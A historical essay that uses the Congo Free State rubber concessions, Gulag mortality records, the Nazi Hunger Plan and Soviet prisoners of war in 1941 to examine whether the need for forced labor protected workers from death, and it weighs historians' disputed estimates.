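A slave owner who worked someone to death at least lost the purchase price, but the companies that collected rubber in the Congo Free State had paid nothing for their workers. Spaniards who held grants of native labor on Hispaniola four centuries earlier had not bought their workers either.

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. The pneumatic tire had raised demand for rubber, which then came only from wild trees and vines, and prices rose to levels that *The legacy of Rubber* (2026) calls unprecedented. In 1892 Leopold granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect rubber in two river basins in the north, and held a majority stake in both. The economists Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), describe a business that needed almost no equipment,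 training or roads, so nearly everything the companies earned came from labor.

An agent counted the men in the villages around a collecting post and set each a quota of about four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Around the post of Baringa, meeting the quota took ten days out of every fourteen. Villages also had to feed the posts. Sentries were usually recruited from other regions so that they would be willing to use force. They whipped, jailed or killed men who fell short, or held their families until the men delivered. In July 1902 the companies' men imprisoned 44 chiefs in the villages around one post. Soldiers had to bring back a human hand for each bullet to prove that they had not wasted it.

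Here the need for labor was a motive for killing. When a company shot a man for missing his quota, it lost his rubber but frightened his neighbors into bringing theirs. Many more people probably died of hunger and disease. Men who spent most of their time in the forest could not tend their fields, harvests failed, and hungry people caught sleeping sickness and other diseases. Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate that 10 million people, about half the population, died between 1880 and 1920. Historians dispute that figure. Nobody had taken a census before the rubber years, and a fall in population also reflects people who fled and children who were never born. The estimate also covers years well after the companies left.

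Abir's contract was for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, so on paper both companies had good reason to preserve their workers and the rubber vines. Three things probably mattered more than the length of the contracts. Local agents earned bonuses for delivering rubber immediately, whatever happened to the village later. The companies had not bought their workers and did not feed them, so a death did not appear in their accounts as a loss. And the high price of wild rubber would not last, because plantations in Asia would soon compete with it. By 1905 the vines in the upper Congo basin were nearly exhausted, and both companies left in 1906, after fourteen years. In *The end of red rubber*, the historian Robert Harms argues that the depletion of rubber shaped the local course of the boom, and that it worked differently in concession areas and free-trade areas.

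When the rubber ran out, the companies left instead of killing the villagers, as the accounting in the previous section would predict for people who grow their own food and cost nothing to keep. Belgium took over the colony in 1908, but *After Red Rubber* documents continued violence by concession companies and soldiers in the Aruwimi District up to 1914.

Lowes and Montero measured the lasting effects of the concessions by comparing people who now live just inside the old borders with people just outside. Leopold's officials drew the borders along river basins when Europeans knew little of the interior, and the land on either side is similar in rainfall, elevation, disease and precolonial population. The concessions are therefore the likely cause of any sudden difference at the border. People inside the borders have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, out of an average of about five, and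 are about 26 percent less wealthy. Women and children there are also shorter for their age.

Villages inside the former concessions are also 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chiefs, perhaps because the companies replaced uncooperative leaders with men who would enforce the quotas. Chiefs there also do less to maintain roads and schools. People inside trust one another more, which Lowes and Montero suggest may be a way of coping with bad leaders. The same comparison along most of the country's other major river basins gives smaller differences, so the basins do not seem to be the cause. There are no records of who fled during the rubber years, and a study of living people cannot show how many died. But the damage is greatest near the posts that collected the most rubber.

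## The Gulag: production goals and mortality in the camp archives

The Soviet government paid nothing to acquire its prisoners, just as the Congo rubber companies had paid nothing to acquire their villagers, but it had to feed them. The Gulag, or Main Administration of Camps, was a department of the secret police and later of the Interior Ministry. From 1930 it ran the labor camps and the "colonies", which mostly held people with shorter sentences. About 18 million prisoners had passed through them by 1955. Gulag clerks recorded food, work and deaths, so researchers can compare what the state wanted from prisoners with how many of them died.

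### The camps as an economy

Camps had production plans, as Soviet industries did. Separate directorates used prisoners to build railways, highways, airfields and factories, to cut timber and to mine metals. In 1940 the NKVD, the police ministry in charge of the camps, made 14 percent of all centrally planned capital investment, according to *The Scale, Structure and Trends of Development*, a history of the NKVD's economic activities. The government was still giving the ministry new factories and building projects when Germany invaded in June 1941.

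Camp doctors sorted prisoners by capacity for work, from fit for heavy labor down to invalid. Even prisoners in the lowest categories often had to work. The Hoover Institution quotes Varlam Shalamov, a writer who survived the Kolyma camps in the far northeast, on one-armed men who spent whole days trampling paths through deep snow. In one camp hospital in 1943, bedridden patients had to work with their hands.

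Prisoners could also shorten their sentences through a credit system that counted a good day's work as more than one day served. The credits cost the state little money, but camps lost their best workers first, as Stalin complained in 1938. A decree banned early release in June 1939 (Ellman 2002, *Soviet Repression Statistics*). Productive prisoners then stayed longer because the state wanted their labor. Credits returned gradually after the war.

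### Food tied to output

Without credits, camps relied more on food and punishment. Each prisoner had a daily work quota, called the norm. Those who met it got the full ration, those who exceeded it got extra, and those who fell short got less.

As a hypothetical example of how this could kill, suppose a prisoner uses 1,800 calories a day to stay alive in the cold and another 1,800 to meet the full norm.

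| Share of norm completed | Calories used | Calories eaten | Daily shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 4,050 | 3,800 | 250 |
| 100% | 3,600 | 3,500 | 100 |
| 70% | 3,060 | 2,200 | 860 |
| 45% | 2,610 | 1,500 | 1,110 |

A healthy prisoner who completes the norm loses weight slowly. If a fever cuts the prisoner's output to 70 percent of the norm, the lighter work burns 540 fewer calories a day, but the ration shrinks by 1,300. The prisoner now loses about a kilogram every nine days and within a few weeks can manage only 45 percent of the norm. The ration falls again, by more than the lighter work saves, and weight loss rises to a kilogram a week, which most people would not survive for a whole winter.

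Working harder does not help prisoners, since the extra food for beating the norm does not make up for the extra effort. Shalamov made the same point about Kolyma, where he thought the large ration was more likely to kill a prisoner than the small one.

This was selection by fitness for work, but it happened every day, and one illness could move a strong worker into the lower group. A commander short of food had a reason to run a camp this way, because he got more timber that month by feeding prisoners who could still fell trees, and the courts would send replacements free of charge.

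Rest and food could stop the decline if they came early enough, and the camps had recovery stations for this purpose. The Interior Ministry reported that in the first half of 1949 these stations took in 129,078 weakened prisoners and made 85,956 of them fully fit for work. The minister was reporting to Stalin and had good reason to exaggerate.

### What the camp records count

*Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov 1993) was the first work in English to make full use of these records. It relies mainly on tables that Gulag statisticians compiled around 1949 for internal use. The table below covers the camps but not the colonies. The death rate is the year's deaths divided by the average of the populations at the start and end of the year.

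| Year | Camp population on January 1 (thousands) | Recorded deaths (thousands) | Death rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 510 | 26 | 4.3 |
| 1935 | 725 | 28 | 3.6 |
| 1936 | 839 | 21 | 2.5 |
| 1937 | 821 | 25 | 2.8 |
| 1938 | 996 | 91 | 7.8 |
| 1939 | 1,317 | 51 | 3.8 |
| 1940 | 1,344 | 47 | 3.3 |
| 1941 | 1,501 | 101 | 6.9 |
| 1942 | 1,416 | 249 | 20.7 |
| 1943 | 984 | 167 | 20.3 |
| 1944 | 664 | 61 | 8.8 |
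| 1945 | 716 | 44 | 6.7 |
| 1946 | 601 | 18 | 2.6 |
| 1947 | 809 | 36 | 3.7 |
| 1948 | 1,108 | 28 | 2.4 |
| 1949 | 1,216 | 16 | 1.2 |
| 1950 | 1,416 | 15 | 1.0 |
| 1951 | 1,534 | 16 | 1.0 |
| 1952 | 1,711 | 14 | 0.8 |

Getty and his coauthors report 1,053,829 recorded deaths in the camps between 1934 and 1953. They did not yet know how many people had died in the colonies, which by the late 1940s held about as many prisoners as the camps. The official total for camps and colonies from 1930 to 1955 is about 1.7 million deaths.

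The earlier peak came in 1933, during the famine in the countryside. The camps recorded 67,297 deaths that year, about 15 percent of their prisoners, not counting Kolyma. These figures also exclude the prisons and colonies that the Soviet republics still ran, which held almost 800,000 people in May 1933. Nobody has established how many of them died.

The recorded figures are probably too low. Camps with important production targets sent their invalids to colonies, which lowered the camps' own death rates. Some clerks also hid deaths under other headings. Nakonechnyi, a historian of Gulag medicine, concluded from the local papers of Siblag, a Siberian camp, that many prisoners listed as escaped in 1933 had died. Getty and colleagues warn that commanders may have overstated their prisoner numbers to get a bigger budget or understated them to get an easier target.

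The camp records may also overstate mortality in some years. A medical report from 1939 gives fewer deaths for the preceding years than the later tables do, and the gap is widest for 1938. Getty and his coauthors suspect that the later tables include prisoners whom the police had shot.

### Releasing the dying

The largest gap in the records comes from prisoners released shortly before they died. In October 1930 the secret police ordered camps to release the old, the very ill and complete invalids, whom officials called "unfit for work ballast". Camp staff called the procedure *aktirovka*, a word that originally referred to the certificate for writing off worn-out clothes or broken machines (Nakonechnyi 2020, *Factory of invalids*).

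In the summer of 1933 officials planned to discharge 64,000 sick and disabled prisoners in ten weeks, about one prisoner in eight. The authorities canceled the procedure in January 1934, restored it that November and cut it back sharply in 1939. Of the 54,000 people the camps released in the first three months of 1940, only three left because of illness.

The practice of releasing prisoners who could not work resumed during the war. In April 1942 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, and the chief prosecutor banned nearly all releases until the end of the war. They exempted invalids, the old, people unfit for work and women with children, but only if the camps could find no use for them. A list of qualifying illnesses issued that autumn included starvation, under medical names, and by 1943 only irreversible starvation qualified. Courts had freed 341,361 people under these rules by May 1944.

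Families or civilian hospitals were officially supposed to look after released prisoners. In 1942 and 1943, hospitals and homes for invalids accepted between 0 and 3.5 percent of them, depending on the place. When camps gave them food for the journey, it was mostly rye bread and salt fish, at best 1,200 to 1,400 calories a day. Some died after their formal release while still inside the camps, and others died on trains or at stations such as Tashkent. In April 1943 the head of the Gulag forbade camps to include these deaths in their statistics.

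These deaths closely fit the definition of lethal neglect. Officials foresaw them, and one prosecutor and one camp judge used phrases such as "hopeless condition" and "will not survive for long". But there is no sign that anyone would have thought the policy had failed if a prisoner recovered at home. Camp officials wanted to save food and guards and to report fewer deaths.

Officials also disagreed about whom to release. Some wanted to get the last bit of work out of the sick, and others wanted to be rid of them. Prosecutors and the Justice Ministry, at least in Moscow, objected to freeing serious offenders. The conflict was sharpest after the theft laws of June 1947, which sent some 300,000 people, many of them starving peasants, to the camps for up to 25 years. The Interior Ministry released many of the weakest almost at once, and in 1947 courts freed 58,326 prisoners on medical grounds.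 The justice minister protested that the camps were pursuing a purely economic agenda. Courts handled 2,895 medical release cases in July 1948 and 680 in September. Prisoners who could not work might therefore have been better off in 1947 than a year later, if someone at home could feed them.

### The dispute over the total

Before the archives opened, the historian Robert Conquest had estimated that 12 million people died in the camps between 1936 and 1950. Viktor Zemskov, the Russian historian who first published the Gulag tables, believed the tables were essentially exact. If he was right, about one prisoner in ten died. The main argument for trusting the tables was that they were secret. Conquest's ally John Keep had compared them with a gangster's tax return. Stephen Wheatcroft, whose *Victims of the Soviet Secret Police* defends the archival figures against Conquest, compared them instead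 with the gangster's private accounts, which have to be accurate because the gangster uses them.

Camp records were secret, but commanders still had a motive to falsify them because they could be prosecuted for a high death rate. Ellman concluded in 2002 that official mortality figures were too low because they left out people who died soon after release, though he did not estimate the number of such deaths. Oleg Khlevniuk, a leading Russian historian of the camps, also thought that releasing sick prisoners made it easy to adjust the figures.

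Golfo Alexopoulos argued for a much higher death toll in *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017), at least six million prisoners, or about 30 percent. Her estimate rests partly on prisoners whom the Gulag's reports listed as "directed to other places of detention". In July 1948 they made up 56 percent of the prisoners recorded as released from the colonies. Alexopoulos took them to be mostly dying prisoners whom the Gulag was removing from its records.

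For the last quarter of 1952, Alexopoulos counts more than 90,000 medical releases, while the Justice Ministry's summary has 1,164. Nakonechnyi argues that the releases Alexopoulos counts were ordinary transfers between camps and colonies. Prisoners' memoirs also describe conditions improving after about 1947, which is hard to reconcile with hidden mortality worse than during the war.

Nakonechnyi estimates 2.5 million deaths, adding 800,000 to 850,000 deaths after release to the official 1.7 million. There are records of 758,443 medical releases between 1941 and 1955, and fragments from the 1930s suggest that the total was about a million. Nakonechnyi assumes that 85 percent of the people released in the crisis years died as a result. The addition would be about 300,000 if 30 percent of all those released had died, and about a million if all of them had.

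The 2.5 million figure seems the best of the three because it is the only one that starts from a count of the people released. But the 85 percent is a judgment based on how starved they were and how they traveled, and nobody has traced what happened to a large sample of them after release. Nakonechnyi (2024) replies to Wheatcroft in *Gulag Medical Releases*. None of these totals includes peasants deported to "special settlements", where Getty and colleagues count 389,521 deaths between 1932 and 1940.

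### Whether the need for work kept prisoners alive

Prisoners died at the highest rates during the war, when workers were scarcest, although they should have been safest then if the need for labor protected them. About 975,000 prisoners went into the armed forces during the war, and the population of the camps and colonies fell from 1.93 million at the start of 1941 to 1.18 million at the start of 1944, according to the series that Marxistarkiv, a Swedish online archive, reproduces from Anne Applebaum's history of the Gulag. About a fifth of the camp prisoners died in each of the two worst years. The army took the fittest men, so those left behind were weaker than the prisoners of 1940, but this can hardly account for a sixfold rise in the death rate.

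Food was even scarcer than labor, and prisoners had the lowest priority for it. Camp mortality peaked in 1933 and 1942–43, and to a lesser extent in 1947, all years when the whole country was hungry. In those years the need for labor helped determine which prisoners ate, but it did not bring more food into the camps.

The Gulag's central administration in Moscow repeatedly ordered camps to reduce deaths and improve medical care, and threatened commanders with punishment. But a commander could reduce deaths in his camp either by feeding prisoners better or by releasing those who were about to die. In early 1943 the head of the Gulag and his chief medical officer openly approved of such releases.

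After the war the orders had more effect. The Interior Ministry raised rations in 1948 and 1949, and the combined death rate in camps and colonies fell from 3.6 percent in 1947 to 0.95 percent in 1950. Average incomes outside the camps had also returned to their prewar level by 1948, so rations may have improved more because the famine ended than because of any new concern for prisoners' work. Medical releases were low by then, so the fall in the death rate was mostly real.

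In 1950 the government began paying wages to most prisoners, after deductions for their keep, because hunger and punishment were not getting enough work out of them. One would expect this of an employer who needs labor and has run out of cheaper ways to get it. The wages cannot have caused the fall in deaths, which had mostly happened by 1949, but they probably helped prisoners buy food afterward.

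Camp death rates also understate how deadly the camps were, because most prisoners were young adults. In January 1937, 73 percent of camp inmates were between 25 and 40 years old, compared with about a quarter of the Soviet population. In peacetime, fewer than 1 percent of people that age would normally die in a year. The camps' death rate of 2.5 percent in 1936, one of their lowest before the war, was therefore high for a workforce that the state had an interest in preserving. Prisoners' chances of survival did not come close to those of free people until the early 1950s.

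### The executions of 1937 and 1938

The need for labor also did not stop the police from shooting people who could work. According to a 1953 secret police summary, the number of people shot on the agency's cases rose from 1,118 in 1936 to a total of 681,692 in 1937 and 1938. That total equaled more than two thirds of the number of prisoners in the camps at the start of 1938.

Ellman estimates that the repression killed between 950,000 and 1.2 million people in those two years, including deaths in custody and soon after release. The range is wide because the police summary leaves out some killings and nobody knows what happened to many of the 644,000 people the camps released in those years. Ellman finds Conquest's estimate of two to three million hard to reconcile with the censuses.

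Some of the victims were already prisoners in the camps, where the state was feeding them and had put them to work. The order that began the largest operation, in July 1937, set a quota of people to shoot for each region and a quota of 10,000 for the camps.

The NKVD ran both the camps and the executions, so the agency that needed workers was also the one killing them. The leadership expected war and feared that hidden enemies would help an invader. This motive resembles the one in the model by Esteban and his coauthors, in which a ruler kills people who might take power later, although the Soviet government faced no armed opposition. The police convicted 1,344,923 people in 1937 and 1938 and shot about half. They were supposed to shoot those they considered most hostile and send the rest to camps or prisons, and physical strength had little influence on the choice.

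Labor was also unusually plentiful then. The camps gained about half a million prisoners in the two years, faster than they could house or feed them, and their death rate nearly tripled in 1938. A commander with too many workers would not have needed the prisoners the police shot. This may be why the executions met so little resistance from people who had production plans to fulfil, but there is much stronger evidence for the security motive than for any calculation about labor.

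### Destruction, waste or a bad investment

In *The Gulag Archipelago*, the former prisoner Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn punned on the official name "corrective-labor camps" by calling them "destructive-labor camps". He thought the system destroyed its prisoners through work and few survived their sentences. But the camps released millions of people, many of them healthy, and even by Alexopoulos's figures most prisoners lived. Researchers have found no general plan to kill prisoners by overwork.

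Solzhenitsyn's phrase, extermination through labor, fits some places and years much better than others. It includes work under conditions known to kill. Officials at the logging camps in the winter of 1942–43 knew that conditions there were killing prisoners, because they had the death reports and were writing the lists of prisoners whose starvation was irreversible.

Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* that the camps were economically unimportant. She wrote that the Soviet government had been able to close many of them without serious damage to the economy, and that forced labor could not be their real purpose because the state could already send any worker anywhere. If she was right, the state barely needed prisoners' work, so that need could not have protected them. The NKVD's share of investment in 1940 makes her view hard to accept in full. Planners gave the camps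 large projects in places where free workers did not want to go, and counted on the results.

The economists Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev, who edited *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), describe a camp system that planners intended to exploit but that lost money. Prisoners produced less than free workers, and the state had to pay for guards as well as food and shelter. This account explains more than the other two, including the release of invalids, which Ellman describes as a way to cut the Gulag's deficit. It also means officials' beliefs about the value of prisoners' labor mattered more than its actual value. Many prisoners may have cost more than they produced, but the state still kept them because planners had counted on their work.

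In March 1953, three weeks after Stalin's death, the new leaders announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million people, mostly those with sentences of up to five years. They also canceled many construction projects that depended on prisoners. The number of people in camps, colonies and prisons fell from 2.62 million at the start of 1953 to 1.47 million a year later. The state sent these prisoners home when it no longer wanted their work, so the need for labor had not merely postponed their killing. Their release is also poor evidence that their work had saved them, since the government had never set out to eliminate most of them and they had families, and often jobs, to go back to.

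## The Nazi Hunger Plan and the planning papers behind it

Soviet planners counted on their prisoners' work even when it lost money. By contrast, weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, the officials preparing the attack concluded that Germany needed the grain of the people in the northern Soviet cities and had no use for their work. Historians call this scheme the Hunger Plan. Its papers are unusual evidence because in them officials assessed the value of the victims' labor before the deaths began. They are much weaker evidence of what German forces later did, or of how many officials agreed.

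### Germany's grain and Backe's arithmetic

Before the war, Germany had imported part of its food. The British blockade cut off overseas supplies, and the army took workers, horses, tractors and fuel away from the farms. Conquest worsened the shortage, because most of the occupied countries had been importers too. By 1941 Germany had used up its grain reserves. Hitler believed that hunger at home had helped to lose the First World War, and he wanted to keep German rations up even if others went hungry.

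The plan came from Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the food ministry. According to Kay (2013), in *The Purpose of the Russian Campaign Is the Decimation of the Slavic Population*, Backe knew by early November 1940 that Hitler meant to attack the Soviet Union. Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, add that Hitler gave Backe a special assignment in February 1941 and in March forbade the armed forces' offices to discuss it with him. Backe had to hide the preparations even from his own minister.

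The agricultural section of the Economic Staff East, the body that would run the economy of the occupied territories, set out Backe's reasoning in guidelines of 23 May 1941. An official from Backe's ministry headed the section. According to the guidelines, Soviet harvests were no larger than before the First World War, so the amount left for export depended on how much people ate. If each person consumed 220 kilograms of grain a year instead of 250, and horses got less too, the country could export almost as much as it once had. For a population of about 170 million, a reduction of 30 kilograms per person comes to about 5 million tons.

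Spread evenly, this was a cut of about an eighth, which would have caused a great deal of hunger but not tens of millions of deaths. The planners did not think they could enforce an even cut. In Poland, Belgium and France, farmers and townspeople lived close together and traded secretly. In the Soviet Union, the planners believed, the regions that produced surplus grain lay far from those that consumed it, so German forces could seal them off from each other and take the surplus. The scale of the expected famine therefore depended on how they chose to collect the grain as well as how much they wanted.

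| Area | Grain | Plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-earth south and southeast | Surplus | Keep farming and take the surplus | Food for the army and Europe |
| Donets basin, in the south | Surplus | Keep heavy industry, as far as food allowed | Industrial output |
| Oil region south of the Caucasus | Deficit | Keep supplying food | Oil, cotton, manganese, copper, and politics |
| Northern forest zone, with Moscow and Leningrad | Deficit | Cut off food and abandon industry | No German interest in its output |

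### The minutes of 2 May and the guidelines of 23 May

On 2 May 1941 General Georg Thomas, head of the armed forces' economics office, met several state secretaries, the senior officials of the ministries, to discuss the invasion. One page of minutes survives, initialed by a major on Thomas's staff, according to a prosecutor in the Nuremberg transcripts on the history website PHDN. The war could go on only "if all armed forces are fed by Russia in the third year of war", which would begin that September, according to the translation on Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union*. The next point was that "many millions of people will be starved to death" if Germany took what it needed. The German original has *zig Millionen*, meaning tens of millions. The document is Nuremberg exhibit 2718-PS, printed on page 84 of volume 31 of the trial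 records.

The guidelines of 23 May (EC-126, volume 36, pages 135 to 157) state that in the forest zone "many tens of millions of people in this area will become redundant" and will have to die or emigrate to Siberia. An earlier passage notes that no trains will be available to take them there. The guidelines allow officials to try to soften the famine by planting more potatoes, but forbid them to send grain from the south, because that would weaken Germany's ability to withstand the blockade. They also rule out rationing, since a ration card would give the population a claim on the German administration.

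The planners undoubtedly foresaw mass death, but whether they intended it is less clear. The remarks about potatoes and Siberia suggest that they would not have minded if people survived without taking anything from Germany, which points to lethal neglect. But they also called the Russians an irreconcilable enemy and proposed cutting off food that the northern cities had always received, which comes close to deliberate elimination.

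### Why the planners had no place for these people's work

Kay (2006) writes in *Exploitation, Resettlement, Mass Murder* that the German leadership expected to defeat the Red Army easily and thought the Soviet state would probably collapse. In a war of a few months, Soviet factories would have had little time to contribute. The planners also wanted most of that industry to disappear for good. Southern Russia was to trade its food for manufactured goods from Germany and Europe, and "Russian competition from the forest zone must, therefore, be abolished", in the translation read out at Nuremberg and reproduced by PHDN.

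Under this plan, a Moscow textile worker therefore produced nothing of value to Germany, or even a net loss, and ate about 250 kilograms of grain a year. The peasants around Moscow were no burden to Germany as long as they fed themselves. The planners expected them to go back to growing grain and potatoes for their own use and, apart from seizing their flax and livestock, took little interest in them. These peasants might have survived that way, though losing their livestock would have made it much harder.

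The planners needed the peasants in the south, however, because without them there would be no harvest. Nuremberg.media's *12 Commandments of How to Deal With Russians* (2021) reproduces Backe's instructions of 1 June 1941 to the officials who would supervise these peasants, which began with the rule that "output alone is decisive".

The Caucasus oil region is the best evidence in these papers that a need for people's output could save them. Like Moscow, it could not feed itself, but the planners insisted on supplying it. They also wanted Soviet grain to go to Belgium and France, whose factories they judged much more useful to the war effort than Russian ones. But they gave political as well as economic reasons for sparing the Caucasus, since they hoped to favor some of the non-Russian peoples. Nobody can know whether the exemption would have held, because German troops never reached Baku,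 the center of the oil industry.

### Where the thirty million comes from

Neither document gives an exact number of expected deaths. Backe spoke of a "surplus population" of 20 to 30 million. The thirty million in the full title of Kay's 2013 chapter comes from Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Erich von dem Bach-Zelewski, an SS general, testified at Nuremberg that Himmler told a gathering of SS leaders before the invasion that the campaign's purpose was to reduce the Slavic population by that number. In November 1941 Hermann Göring, who was in charge of the occupied Soviet economy, told the Italian foreign minister that 20 to 30 million people would starve in Russia that year.

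The number probably came from population figures. The Soviet population had grown by about 30 million since the eve of the First World War, mostly in the cities, and the planners blamed this growth for the loss of Russia's grain exports. The number also roughly matches their estimate that the northern and Ural industrial regions drew 5 to 10 million tons of grain a year from the farming zone, enough for 20 to 40 million people at 250 kilograms a head. The planners seem to have counted the people who ate the grain they wanted. They did not forecast how many would die, which would have depended on who could flee, hide food or grow it.

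Some writers give a range of 31 to 45 million. It seems to come from Generalplan Ost, a separate German scheme for settling eastern Europe, in which officials discussed deporting 31 million of 45 million inhabitants.

### Plan, concept or demand

Kay argues that Backe's idea became state policy with the support of Germany's military leadership, ministries and political elite. He compared the meeting of 2 May with the Wannsee conference of January 1942, at which German officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Christian Gerlach also treats mass starvation as a settled plan, as does the economic historian Adam Tooze in *The Wages of Destruction*. Gerlach's 1999 book on German rule in Belarus made the minutes of the 2 May meeting central to the subject.

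Arnold and Lübbers reject much of this. In their view the minutes record Backe's demands, which the note-taker labeled the "result", and contain no decision by those present. No attendance list survives. Kay had placed Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied east, and General Alfred Jodl, Hitler's chief operations officer, at the meeting, but Rosenberg's own papers and the armed forces' war diary record that the two met each other that day. Kay had also taken a second document for another set of minutes, which Arnold and Lübbers identify as Thomas's agenda for the meeting, now in file RW 19/739 of the military archive in Freiburg. Most importantly, Hitler never signed the draft directive to Göring on how to exploit the conquered land, and neither man issued an order of that kind before the invasion.

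Thomas had asked in March whether Germany should exploit the Soviet economy or cannibalize it. On 5 May, three days after hearing Backe, he wrote a memorandum that again urged more production of oil, grain and scarce materials. His office needed Soviet output, at least for a time, so it had a reason to keep some workers alive, but Backe had Hitler's support.

Arnold and Lübbers are convincing about who attended and about the missing order. Their argument weakens the larger claim less, because they accept that Backe acted on Hitler's instructions and that Hitler had decided millions of deaths were acceptable. They explain the unsigned directive partly by the leadership's fear that it would leak and meet resistance in the army, which implies that the leadership had something to hide. The 23 May guidelines also state that the highest authorities had approved their approach, though Backe's subordinates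 wrote them and had an interest in saying so.

The planning papers contain no method for carrying out the policy, and Kay concedes that the economic planners had no clear idea how to put it into practice. The papers contain a purpose, a map and an estimate of tonnage, but no timetable and no assignment of troops. The historian Johannes Hürter prefers the term "hunger calculus" to "hunger plan", which fits these documents rather well.

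At Nuremberg in December 1945, the prosecution called the guidelines "a studied plan to murder millions of innocent people through starvation" (transcript on PHDN). The judges were more cautious, finding that German forces had confiscated food on a large scale in complete disregard of the inhabitants' needs. That finding concerns seizures and does not depend on anyone having sealed off a zone. The judges also quoted Rosenberg, who on 20 June 1941 had denied any duty to feed the Russians from the southern surplus and called this "a harsh necessity, bare of any feelings" (passage on PHDN).

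Tooze's *22 June 1941*, a 2026 post for the 85th anniversary of the invasion, describes euphoria among SS staffs at the news of the coming attack, because the Soviet Union seemed to offer room for German settlers and a place to dispose of unwanted people. For the SS, the famine would have served these aims as well as supplying grain.

### What German forces carried out

Most of the thirty million people whom the planners expected to die survived because the Red Army kept Germany from capturing Moscow and the Urals. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the occupiers starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens to death between 1941 and 1944, about a seventh of the number the planners expected. More than half of the dead were prisoners of war.

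The siege of Leningrad, now St. Petersburg, came closest to carrying out the plan. German troops cut the last land route in September 1941, and the siege lasted until January 1944. About a million people died, most of them in the first winter. In late September 1941 the German naval staff passed on Hitler's decision to refuse any offer of surrender, on the ground that Germany could not and should not feed the inhabitants. An army that wants to capture a city has a reason to accept its surrender, so the refusal is strong evidence that starvation was more than a means of forcing the garrison to give up. A shortage of forces also mattered, since Hitler had moved the tanks from Leningrad to the attack on Moscow. In 1948 an American tribunal declined to convict the German commander, Wilhelm von Leeb, over the siege, because the laws of war at the time allowed an army to starve a defended town.

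Inside Leningrad, the Soviet authorities rationed food according to people's work. At the worst point, from late November to late December 1941, manual workers got 250 grams of bread a day, while office workers, dependents and children got 125.

The Germans captured Kyiv in September 1941 and Kharkiv in October. They sent Kyiv no food, and police on the roads took produce from people trying to bring it in. Snyder puts deaths from hunger at about 50,000 in Kyiv and 20,000 in Kharkiv, while another estimate for Kharkiv is 80,000. The difference is hard to settle because both cities also lost many people to flight, deportation and shootings. Elsewhere the occupiers never closed off whole regions, and by the end of 1941 they had given up on starving entire populations.

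### Why the plan stopped short

The officials who met on 2 May already doubted that Germany had enough troops. Their minutes include a request for labor-service units or army reserves to guard "the vast areas between the main roads". By the autumn the front ran from the Baltic to the Black Sea, and almost every fit soldier was on it. Sealing the forest zone would have meant guarding a line of a thousand kilometers or more behind the front, against people who had strong reasons to cross it. Officials also feared that cutting off the cities completely would set off uprisings they could not put down.

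The planners also misjudged the geography. Kyiv and Kharkiv lay in the south, near the farms, so food growers and consumers there were not separated in the way that was supposed to make the plan workable. Townspeople walked to the villages and traded clothes and tools for flour and potatoes. The kind of black market that the planners had blamed for their difficulties in Poland and Belgium kept many people in Ukraine alive.

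The army's need for local workers came later and had a narrower effect. After the offensive failed before Moscow in December 1941, the army faced a longer war and needed people to repair railways, clear snow and work in its depots. But the occupiers had already begun to ration food by how useful people were. Economic directives of 19 November 1941, which appear in Harvard Law School's *Directives for the Operation of the Economy in the Newly-Occupied Eastern Territories*, set separate rations for workers, people without work and Jews. In the cities behind the central part of the front, the Jewish ration was at most 420 calories a day. Feferman's *Dying Hungry* (2021) describes a quarrel among German officials over whether to feed Jews who could work or starve all Jews.

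The order of priority for food was the same everywhere. Under a memorandum read at Nuremberg, which PHDN also reproduces, the German authorities would feed fighting troops first, then other soldiers and German civilians; "only then comes the population of the occupied territories". Useful workers moved up within that last group, but the group as a whole got no more food. The historian Christoph Dieckmann describes the outcome as a failure of the Hunger Plan followed by a selective hunger policy.

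Comparing Leningrad with Kharkiv suggests how far the need for workers limited starvation. The Germans had no use for Leningrad's workers and had enough troops to surround the city, and roughly a third of the inhabitants died. In Kharkiv, the army governed the city itself and employed people in its repair shops. A much smaller share starved there, but still tens of thousands. Part of the difference must be due to the villages around Kharkiv, which people could reach on foot. Soviet soldiers in German camps could not leave to find food, and about two million of them had died by February 1942, when German industry was already asking for workers.

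## Soviet prisoners of war in 1941 and 1942: the same captives before and after their labor was wanted

German forces had too few men to seal off the regions they meant to starve, but they could confine prisoners in camps with few guards. By the end of 1941 they had captured about 3.35 million Soviet soldiers, about two million of whom were dead by the following spring. In the meantime, Hitler decided that German industry needed the prisoners' labor. Because the captor and the camps stayed the same while the value of that labor rose, the case is unusually close to a before-and-after test of whether the need for people's labor keeps them alive.

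The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because some German offices had wanted this labor from the start. *Memorandum of a meeting on plans to use 500,000 Soviet POWs* (Krull, 1941) shows that on 4 July 1941, less than two weeks after the invasion, officials at the armed forces' economics office were discussing work for half a million prisoners, some of them in Germany. Hitler did not give permission until the autumn.

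### Captives without a use

The Germans captured most of the prisoners in a few huge encirclements. They claimed about 320,000 near Minsk by early July, 310,000 at Smolensk and 100,000 at Uman by early August, 665,000 at Kyiv in September and more than 660,000 at Vyazma and Bryansk in October. Captures then fell sharply and almost stopped after the battle of Moscow in December.

Pohl (2009), in *Die Herrschaft der Wehrmacht*, a history of German military rule in the Soviet Union, describes how little the army had prepared for its prisoners. Near Minsk, about 140,000 men lived for a time in an open field. Economic offices asked for 700,000 prisoners to work in Germany, but Hitler at first refused, then in August allowed up to 120,000. The authorities feared that the prisoners would spread Bolshevism, and keeping them away from Germans required many guards. Kobylarz-Buła (2023), in *Soviet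 POWs in Wehrmacht Camps*, adds that even these 120,000 could work only for the armed forces, in large gangs on building sites and land reclamation.

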